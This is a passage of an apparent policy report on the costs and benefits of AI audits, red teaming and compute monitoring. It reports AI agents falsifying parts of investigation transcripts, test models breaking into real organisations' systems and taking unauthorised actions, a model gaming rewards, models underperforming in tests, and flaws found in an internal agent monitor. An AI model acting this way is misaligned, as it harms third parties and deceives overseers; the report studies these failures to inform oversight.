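The main weakness of break-even analysis is that any measure passes if the assumed loss is large enough. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans. At $10 million per life, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion, and the $200 million regime needs to lower the annual probability by only one in 17 million to break even. A rule requiring developers to print their safety frameworks on paper, costing $1 million a year, would need to lower it by only one in 3.4 billion, and nobody could establish whether printing has an effect that small.

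Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to give handing over the wallet a positive expected value.

A small reduction in probability can be credible if there is evidence for it. The American spending on asteroid defence discussed earlier bought an estimated reduction of 0.0012 percentage points over ten years, and astronomers can base such an estimate on counts of asteroids and calculations of their paths. A small required reduction becomes a problem when the available evidence cannot distinguish it from zero.

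Analysts can partly guard against this by capping the benefit at the total expected loss, as the table above does. LaTourrette and Willis use the same limit, treating a rule as unjustified on these grounds if it costs more than that. The cap also applies to the combined benefit of several measures. However, it barely limits spending when the possible loss is enormous. A 0.1 percent annual chance of losing $3.4 quadrillion is an expected loss of $3.4 trillion a year, so the cap would allow spending up to about 11 percent of US output.

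### Requiring a mechanism

A better safeguard is to require a measure's supporters to explain how it would achieve the required reduction. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) points out that break-even analysis does not by itself establish a link between a rule and its expected benefits. The Mercatus Center's reviewers check whether an agency has a coherent and testable theory of how its rule would work.

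The $200 million regime could work through the audit chain described earlier, in which 50 percent of dangerous flaws are in scope, auditors detect 60 percent of those, and 35 percent of the detected flaws are fixed. To justify its cost, the regime would have to remove a fifth of the risk. Better detection alone could not achieve this, because auditors would have to find 114 percent of the flaws in scope. With detection at 60 percent, developers or regulators would have to fix about 67 percent of the flaws that auditors report. A regulator can measure the share fixed within a few years, without waiting for a catastrophe. If it stays near 35 percent, the regime is not paying for itself on these assumptions.

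This is close to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a conditional justification. In a passage that CISA quotes, he argues that stating the assumptions under which a rule's benefits exceed its costs lets people judge whether they are plausible and revisit them as new information arrives. But a mechanism can sound convincing and still have a tiny effect. The requirement also favours measures aimed at known dangers. An incident database might be most useful for revealing a kind of failure nobody had thought of, which its supporters could not describe in advance.

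### Counting harms and alternatives

A measure can also make a catastrophe more likely, for example by leaking confidential information or giving false reassurance. The analyst has to subtract that increase from the measure's reduction in risk before comparing the result with the break-even point. If audits lower the annual probability of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points but leaks raise it by 0.015, the net reduction is 0.015 points, less than the 0.02 the $200 million regime needs to break even.

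Counting such harms means that a measure no longer passes automatically just because the possible loss is enormous. With $3.4 quadrillion at stake, raising the risk by one in 17 million would cost as much as lowering it by the same amount would save. Legislators would still not know which effect is larger, and opponents could block almost any measure by imagining a tiny increase in risk. Claims of harm, like claims of benefit, therefore need a stated mechanism.

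A measure that breaks even may still be a poor use of money. At $10 million per life, the $200 million regime must produce benefits worth 20 lives a year to break even. If a road-safety programme could save a life for every $2 million, the same sum would save 100 lives. If the $1 trillion loss represents 100,000 deaths, the regime would have to lower the annual probability by 0.1 percentage points, the entire starting risk, to save as many.

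When two measures address the same catastrophe, the size of the loss does not affect which is the better purchase. If audits lower the catastrophe's probability by 0.02 points and better security against theft lowers it by 0.03 points for the same money, security is the better purchase whether the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $3.4 quadrillion. But this comparison requires the estimates of effectiveness that break-even analysis was supposed to avoid. Gibson and Tang see environmental regulation as a useful model, where a standardised metric of regulatory risk could make different rules easier to compare.

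Rejecting a measure may not free up money for an alternative. Developers pay most of the cost of an audit mandate, so a legislature that rejects one does not gain $200 million to spend on safer roads unless it taxes the companies instead.

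## What do audits cost, and what do they achieve?

An audit takes up the time of skilled people on both sides, as well as computing power and a secure place to work. It may also hold up a release. An analyst can add these costs together:

audit cost = auditors' time + computing + developer's staff time + secure access + expected cost of delay

Some of the best-known audits have no price because the auditor does not charge for them. METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, relies on donations instead of fees from the companies it assesses. But it publishes enough about its staffing and computing for an outsider to estimate what such work costs.

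### The bill for one audit

The clearest figure for computing costs comes from an investigation of OpenAI. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 700 of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the investigation's computing cost, in a footnote, at roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of a company's models. METR received the credits for free. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), OpenAI supplied them, and the investigators used a model from the same family as the attackers.

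The computing bill was about $400,000, or $300 per transcript, because METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and gave much of the reading to AI agents. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and METR published four weeks after the first visit. Even if all three had worked full-time for those four weeks, at the $290 an hour that California's economists assumed for a leading auditor, their time would have cost about $139,000, about a third of the computing bill. If OpenAI charges customers more than it spends to provide the computing, the computing cost society less than $400,000.

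METR's later assessment of Anthropic gives a better idea of staff time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. That is close to the 1,250 hours California's economists expected for a cybersecurity audit of a very large business. The table combines figures from both METR projects with invented figures for the remaining costs.

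| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' time | 1,100 hours at $290 | $319,000 | Anthropic assessment and California's hourly fee |
| Computing | API credits | $400,000 | OpenAI investigation |
| Developer's staff time | 1,000 hours at $200 | $200,000 | Invented |
| Secure access | Equipment, workspace and security checks | $150,000 | Invented |
| **Total before delay** | | **$1.07 million** | |
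| Delay | 10% chance of holding up a release for a week | $3.6 million | Earlier estimate of $152.5 million for a month's delay; probability invented |

Even a small chance of delaying a release adds more to an audit's expected cost than all other expenses combined. An annual audit of a company's practices can avoid this cost if the company is allowed to release models while the auditors work. Without delay, the audit costs almost the same as the $1.05 million annual benefit in the earlier example of a $1 billion accident. Specialists are scarce and may charge more than $290 an hour. At $1,000 an hour, the audit would cost $1.85 million, excluding any delay.

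An audit requires the developer's staff to answer questions, assemble data and decide what the auditors may publish. Giving auditors secure access can also take a lot of preparation. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Auditors who hold confidential information also need to protect their own systems. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes the attackers did not reach sensitive information.

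Annual audits of ten large developers, at $1.07 million each, would cost $10.7 million a year. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, although that money also pays for research and other projects. Finding qualified auditors and getting them access may therefore be harder than paying for the audits.

### How much confidence does the money buy?

A buyer of audits also needs to know how much to trust a clean result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides at low levels and check more of it independently at high ones.

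| Level | What the auditor can establish | Access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on company information | Limited non-public information | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public information | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
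| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Deeper access across the organisation | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, while ruling out materially significant deception by the company | Enough to verify the company's evidence independently | Not yet feasible |

An auditor may need information about the inner workings of models, training processes and the allocation of computing power, as well as governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they call for research and pilot audits to change that.

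The Hugging Face investigation shows some of the technical obstacles to auditing. To rule out deception, an auditor must know that the records are complete and that nobody has altered them. METR's datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. The AI agents METR used to help read the transcripts were often unreliable. These problems arose even though METR found OpenAI forthcoming, and a company that wanted to hide something could make the work much harder.

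Deeper audits cost more, and after some point each extra dollar usually finds less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 20 percent chance of having a serious hidden flaw and that auditors never raise false alarms. If p is that chance and d is the share of flaws the audit detects, then

chance of a flaw after a clean report = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Audit | Cost | Share of flaws detected | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance that the audit finds a flaw | Extra cost per additional percentage point |
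|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $500,000 | 40% | 13% | 8% | $62,500 |
| Deep | $2 million | 80% | 4.8% | 16% | $187,500 |
| Exhaustive | $20 million | 99% | 0.25% | 19.8% | $4.7 million |

The last column divides each increase in cost by the increase in the chance of finding a flaw. If developers fix every flaw that auditors find, and an unfixed flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, each added percentage point is worth $100,000. That justifies the basic audit but not the extra cost of the deep one. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, each point is worth $100 million, which easily justifies even the exhaustive audit. The extra cost of the exhaustive audit is justified once the possible loss exceeds about $47 billion.

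Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks, so they recommend continuous monitoring between periodic reviews. This could turn much of an audit's cost into a permanent expense. Several contributors to the paper, including three from METR, work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit from more demand for audits, so their case for auditing should be examined carefully, though they also admit that nobody can yet deliver the two highest levels.

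### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026 shows what auditors can learn from deep access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, the company and outsiders have less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and about fifteen staff interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through, which would have examined how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion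 on that question.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much its estimates varied.

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
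| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the assessment team agreed with the overall estimate.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers to accelerate. That reason is plausible, since a guide to faster AI research could itself increase risk, but it is also convenient for a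 company with trade secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Congress should demand the full report, which would let officials check the evidence without publishing it.

Anthropic had redacted nothing from a lighter METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although older terms let the company veto publication. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and saw much less, so the absence of redactions does not make theirs the more informative audit.

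### Did any decision change?

METR's most specific criticism concerned Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

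A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

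Anthropic changed its public position in November. Early that month, it said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

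The timing is consistent with METR having influenced Anthropic, but also with other explanations. Anthropic already had the data and had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. It also based the new statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Estimating the audit's benefit would require knowing what Anthropic would have disclosed without METR and whether the disclosure led anyone to take a precaution. A change to a training or release plan would be much stronger evidence of a benefit, but no such change is publicly known.

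METR's other work had clearer effects. During the Hugging Face investigation, it told OpenAI that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a broader set of transcripts. Separately, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, though METR has not verified this. Their 240 hours of testing would cost about $70,000 at $290 an hour, so fixing even one serious weakness could justify the expense.

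Criticism does not always improve a company's next report. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic later gave METR much deeper access, but METR still found a misleading statement in the August report.

### Can an unpaid auditor still depend on the company?

METR avoids the usual conflict of interest by refusing payment, but any auditor that a company can exclude has a reason to avoid offending it. In another footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. This affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

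The company can also limit the investigation itself. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents, its own investigation process and its planned remedies from METR's Hugging Face work. METR could therefore explain much of what the agents had done, but could not assess whether OpenAI's response would prevent another attack.

Gyges (2026) is blunter, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under review would generally have a conflict of interest. During the Anthropic assessment, one METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and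 had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. But METR publicly contradicted the company's August report, which a wholly captured auditor would probably not have done. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying auditors. Researchers have tested some of these ideas in other industries.

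### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

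Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but 59 percent actually did. The reforms made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than character. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system.

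Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported at most about 12 percent of violations (7 divided by 59). If AI auditors reported the same share of the dangerous flaws within their scope, instead of the 60 percent in the earlier example, the annual benefit of the audit would fall from $1.05 million to $210,000. Preventing this could be fairly cheap. If ten developers each paid $1.07 million into a common fund and a regulator repeated two of the ten audits in full, the total cost would rise from $10.7 million to about $12.8 million a year. Illinois instead has each developer hire its own auditor, which is closer to Gujarat's old system.

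The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it does not show how much each contributed. More checking alone may achieve little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a separate experiment by the same four economists, which doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants by adding randomly assigned visits. Compliance rose only slightly, because the regulator's own inspectors had already been better at finding the worst polluters than the random visits were.

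The comparison with AI has limits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions and show that the first reading was wrong, but no instrument measures whether a frontier model is safe. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that broke the rules. Because few auditors are qualified to assess AI, random assignment would often give a developer the auditor it would have picked anyway.

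### Financial controls and hiring software

American financial auditing shows what can happen when companies still pay their auditors but someone else inspects the audits. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate, and larger companies must have an outside auditor check those controls. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

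Some foreign governments did not let the board inspect auditors in their countries, so researchers could compare those auditors with ones the board could inspect. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors whom the board could inspect more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls and doubts about whether clients would survive. The possibility of inspection therefore seems to make auditors more willing to report bad news even when the client pays them, although countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways.

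It is less clear whether the audits are worth their cost. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies above and below a threshold of $75 million in publicly held shares. Those below it could delay compliance. Compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but it roughly doubled audit fees and reduced the market value of small firms. Later costs appear lower. The Government Accountability Office (2025), in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, when companies lost their exemption from the outside check of controls.

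*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) reached a more favourable result by studying small companies exempt from that outside check. It estimated that between 2007 and 2014 the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees but cost them $719 million in future earnings, because some wrongly reported that their controls worked and left the problems unfixed. A similar estimate would be harder to make for frontier AI, because researchers could study thousands of companies with comparable accounts and frequent errors, while frontier AI has only a handful of developers and no such record of failures.

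New York City's law on hiring software is closer in subject but offers weaker evidence of success. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found published audits for only 18. The law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell whether the other 373 were breaking it.

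Official checks missed many potential violations. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Frontier developers would find it harder to escape notice because the state laws cover only a few very large companies, but an AI regulator without skilled staff could still miss a poor audit. The New York studies counted missing audits and notices, so they do not show whether the audits employers published made hiring fairer.

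## What does red teaming cost, and when is a test worth running?

Red teaming usually examines one model or system, so it can cost much less than an audit of a whole company. An automated test may need only a few hundred dollars of computing, while a trial with human volunteers can cost hundreds of thousands. But even a cheap test wastes money if its result won't change what anyone does, as when a developer would release the model whatever the red team found, or would add every safeguard even after a clean result.

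The value of information is how much a test improves the expected outcome of a decision, before subtracting the test's price. *A guide to value of information methods* describes the approach as well established in health economics, where analysts use it to compare policies.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without further safeguards would cause a loss of $1,000 million. Full safeguards would cost $20 million and eliminate the danger. Without a test, the developer should pay for the safeguards, because releasing the model without them carries an expected loss of $50 million.

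Now suppose that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. If the developer adds safeguards only when the test flags the model, its expected loss has two parts:

- safeguards: (5% × 80% + 95% × 10%) × $20 million = $2.7 million
- missed dangers: 5% × 20% × $1,000 million = $10 million

The total falls from $20 million to $12.7 million, so the test is worth $7.3 million. The developer should run it if it costs less than that.

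If the test caught only 50 percent of dangerous models, it would be worth nothing. A model that passed would still have a 2.8 percent chance of being dangerous, for an expected loss of $28 million, so the developer should buy the safeguards whatever the result. On these figures, a test must catch at least 65 percent of dangerous models to have any value.

Even a perfect test would be worth only $19 million, because the developer would still have to pay for safeguards when the model was dangerous. Analysts call this ceiling the expected value of perfect information. It is useful when planning research because no test of this model is worth more than that.

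The table keeps the 80 percent test and changes the chance that the model is dangerous.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 1% | Release | $10 million | $4.1 million | $5.9 million |
| 2% | Either | $20 million | $6.3 million | $13.7 million |
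| 5% | Add safeguards | $20 million | $12.7 million | $7.3 million |
| 20% | Add safeguards | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |

The test is most valuable at 2 percent, where releasing the model and adding safeguards are equally good choices. Below about 0.25 percent, the developer should release even a model that the test flags, and above about 8.4 percent it should add safeguards even to one that passes. Outside that range, the test is pointless because its result would not change the developer's decision.

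Red teaming often shows a developer what to fix, which is one of its main benefits and one the example leaves out. Suppose safeguards chosen without a test remove only half the danger, while those based on a test result remove all of it. The best choice without a test then has an expected loss of $45 million, and the 80 percent test is worth $32.3 million. Even the 50 percent test is worth $17.6 million. A weak test can thus be a good purchase if it finds specific faults the developer can repair, but a poor one if it only gives the model a pass or a fail.

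### The price of a run and the price of a test

Automated tests are often cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of AI agents on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). On one programming benchmark, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the software around it.

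Repeated testing can be expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that developing an agent can take dozens of benchmark runs, at several hundred dollars each. Forty runs at $300 would cost $12,000. The paper proposes predicting the outcome of a run and stopping early when confidence in the prediction is high enough. These benchmarks mostly measure useful skills such as programming, but a red team can automate tests of dangerous abilities in the same way.

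A realistic test can cost far more to build than to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50.

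At those medians, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and the 11 completed runs of GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $6,700. But AISI and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing the range. If five people had worked on it full-time at $200 an hour (both figures are invented), the range would have cost about $800,000, more than 100 times as much as the runs. That adds almost $35,000 to the cost of each run if it is divided among 23 runs, or $800 if it is divided among 1,000.

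The institute therefore gets better value from a range that stays useful for a long time. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Zero Energy can still measure weaker models, and AISI plans to test models from other companies. But if two models both succeed every time, the range can only be used to compare their speed and cost.

Trials with people are more expensive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the laboratory trial whose outcome the forecasters discussed earlier tried to predict. The 153 novices attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an illustrative $25 an hour, their pay alone would be about $566,000.

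| Test | Cost of running it | Cost of preparing it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent run in Kapoor and Stroebl's study | Less than $2 | Low, because the benchmarks already existed |
| One agent on eight benchmarks | About $800 | Low, for the same reason |
| One successful run on Zero Energy | $168 or $429 (medians) | About $800,000, with invented staffing |
| Novice laboratory trial | About $566,000 in pay, at an invented rate | Laboratory, staff, materials and safety training |

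### What did the expensive trial establish?

Only nine of the 153 novices finished all three core tasks, and those with AI did no better than those with only the internet. But the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made no difference or even reduced the chance of success.

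So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

These chances are similar to the catch rate in the worked example, where a test that caught 36 percent of dangerous models would be worth nothing and one that caught 73 percent would be worth about $3.9 million. A trial can therefore cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and still be too weak to justify dropping a safeguard. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, which would reveal earlier that the tasks were too hard.

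### When the test causes the harm

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In another, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

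Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In September, it published an assessment of all four and described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

A rough calculation shows how much such harm could add to the cost of testing. The July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. In the US cybersecurity agency's figures, used earlier in the break-even calculation, the loss from a typical recorded incident is $266,000 and the average is $25 million. If each of the three incidents cost the typical amount, they would add about $6 to the cost of every run. If each cost the average, they would add about $530, which is about three times the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Nobody has published the real losses, so they could lie outside that range.

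The UK institute had its own incident in the same month. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, across 10 of 122 runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm. In this case the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, which makes a test more realistic but gives a model real targets.

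Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new precautions. The company paused its hacking tests while it added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment. It also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check the isolation before every test, state which targets are off limits and monitor runs in real time. These steps make testing slower and more expensive. If they prevented three such incidents, they would be worth up to $75 million on the higher estimate of losses.

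### What a clean result can miss

In July, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of behaviour this severe. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted targets and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

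More runs of the old tests would probably not have helped. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review involved break-ins, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 4 percent chance of including one. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise around the same kind of situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Three runs of that exercise would reveal the behaviour more than 99 percent of the time, but it is hard to think of the right exercise before an accident has shown what to test.

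Models can also perform worse in tests than elsewhere, and rephrasing a harmful request can get past safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Both problems lower the true catch rate, perhaps without the developer knowing. Suppose the developer in the worked example believes its test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, but the true figure is 50 percent. It will release every model that passes, for an expected loss of $27.4 million. It would have done better to skip the test and spend $20 million on safeguards.

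Results also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier range, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. By December, AISI had reported that two models beat a much harder network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier failures on that harder network were accurate results for that model but a poor guide to how its successors would perform.

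Counting partial progress can give some warning of a jump. On the earlier range, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22. Counting only complete successes would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that could barely start. Step counts cannot show how large the next improvement will be, so a developer needs to test each new model and leave a margin for error. Because models keep improving, Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the novice trial's result as a worst-case estimate.

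A test can exaggerate danger as well as miss it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons for caution about Zero Energy. The range had no human defenders, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones. But AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance might have made the models more successful. The result is good evidence of a rapid gain in hacking ability, but it does not show how likely a model is to break into a particular company.

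### Do developers act on the results?

OpenAI's preparations for GPT-6 Astra are a fairly clear example of a test affecting safeguards. After early tests, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, so it expanded its tests of the safeguards and security controls it would need before release. It also used weaknesses that automated red teaming had found to improve the safeguards. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, the new model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

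The share of requests that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 percent. Red teaming does not account for the whole drop, because OpenAI also used new training techniques. The protection is weaker against persistent users. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI partly addresses this by applying stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

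AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra probably had less effect on OpenAI's decisions. The institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it later that month with a "Critical" rating. If OpenAI would have chosen the same rating and safeguards anyway, the test had no decision value for the company. It could still be valuable to others. After AISI published the results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences. At the invented building cost of $800,000, the range would pay for itself if that warning prevented about three typical incidents at $266,000 each.

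In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. After the July incidents, the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs of the simulated exercise, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain the improvement, but it found no single cause of the original problem and is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

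These cases provide better evidence of fixes and interrupted training than of delayed releases. Outsiders can rarely detect a delay, because companies seldom announce the release date they would otherwise have chosen. A developer could make the effect of red teaming easier to judge by stating before each test which results would postpone a release and which would trigger extra safeguards. If the developer cannot name any such result, the test is worth running only if other people would learn enough from it to justify the expense.

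## What does compute monitoring cost, and what could it detect?

Compute monitoring could alert officials to a large training run that nobody has announced, whereas auditors and red teams examine developers and models they already know about. Its main forms range from paperwork to controls built into chips.

| Form | Who pays | What officials could learn | Ways around it | How easily it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
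| Developer reports | Developers | Who plans a large training run or owns a large cluster | Staying silent or undercounting compute | Repeal stops the work at once |
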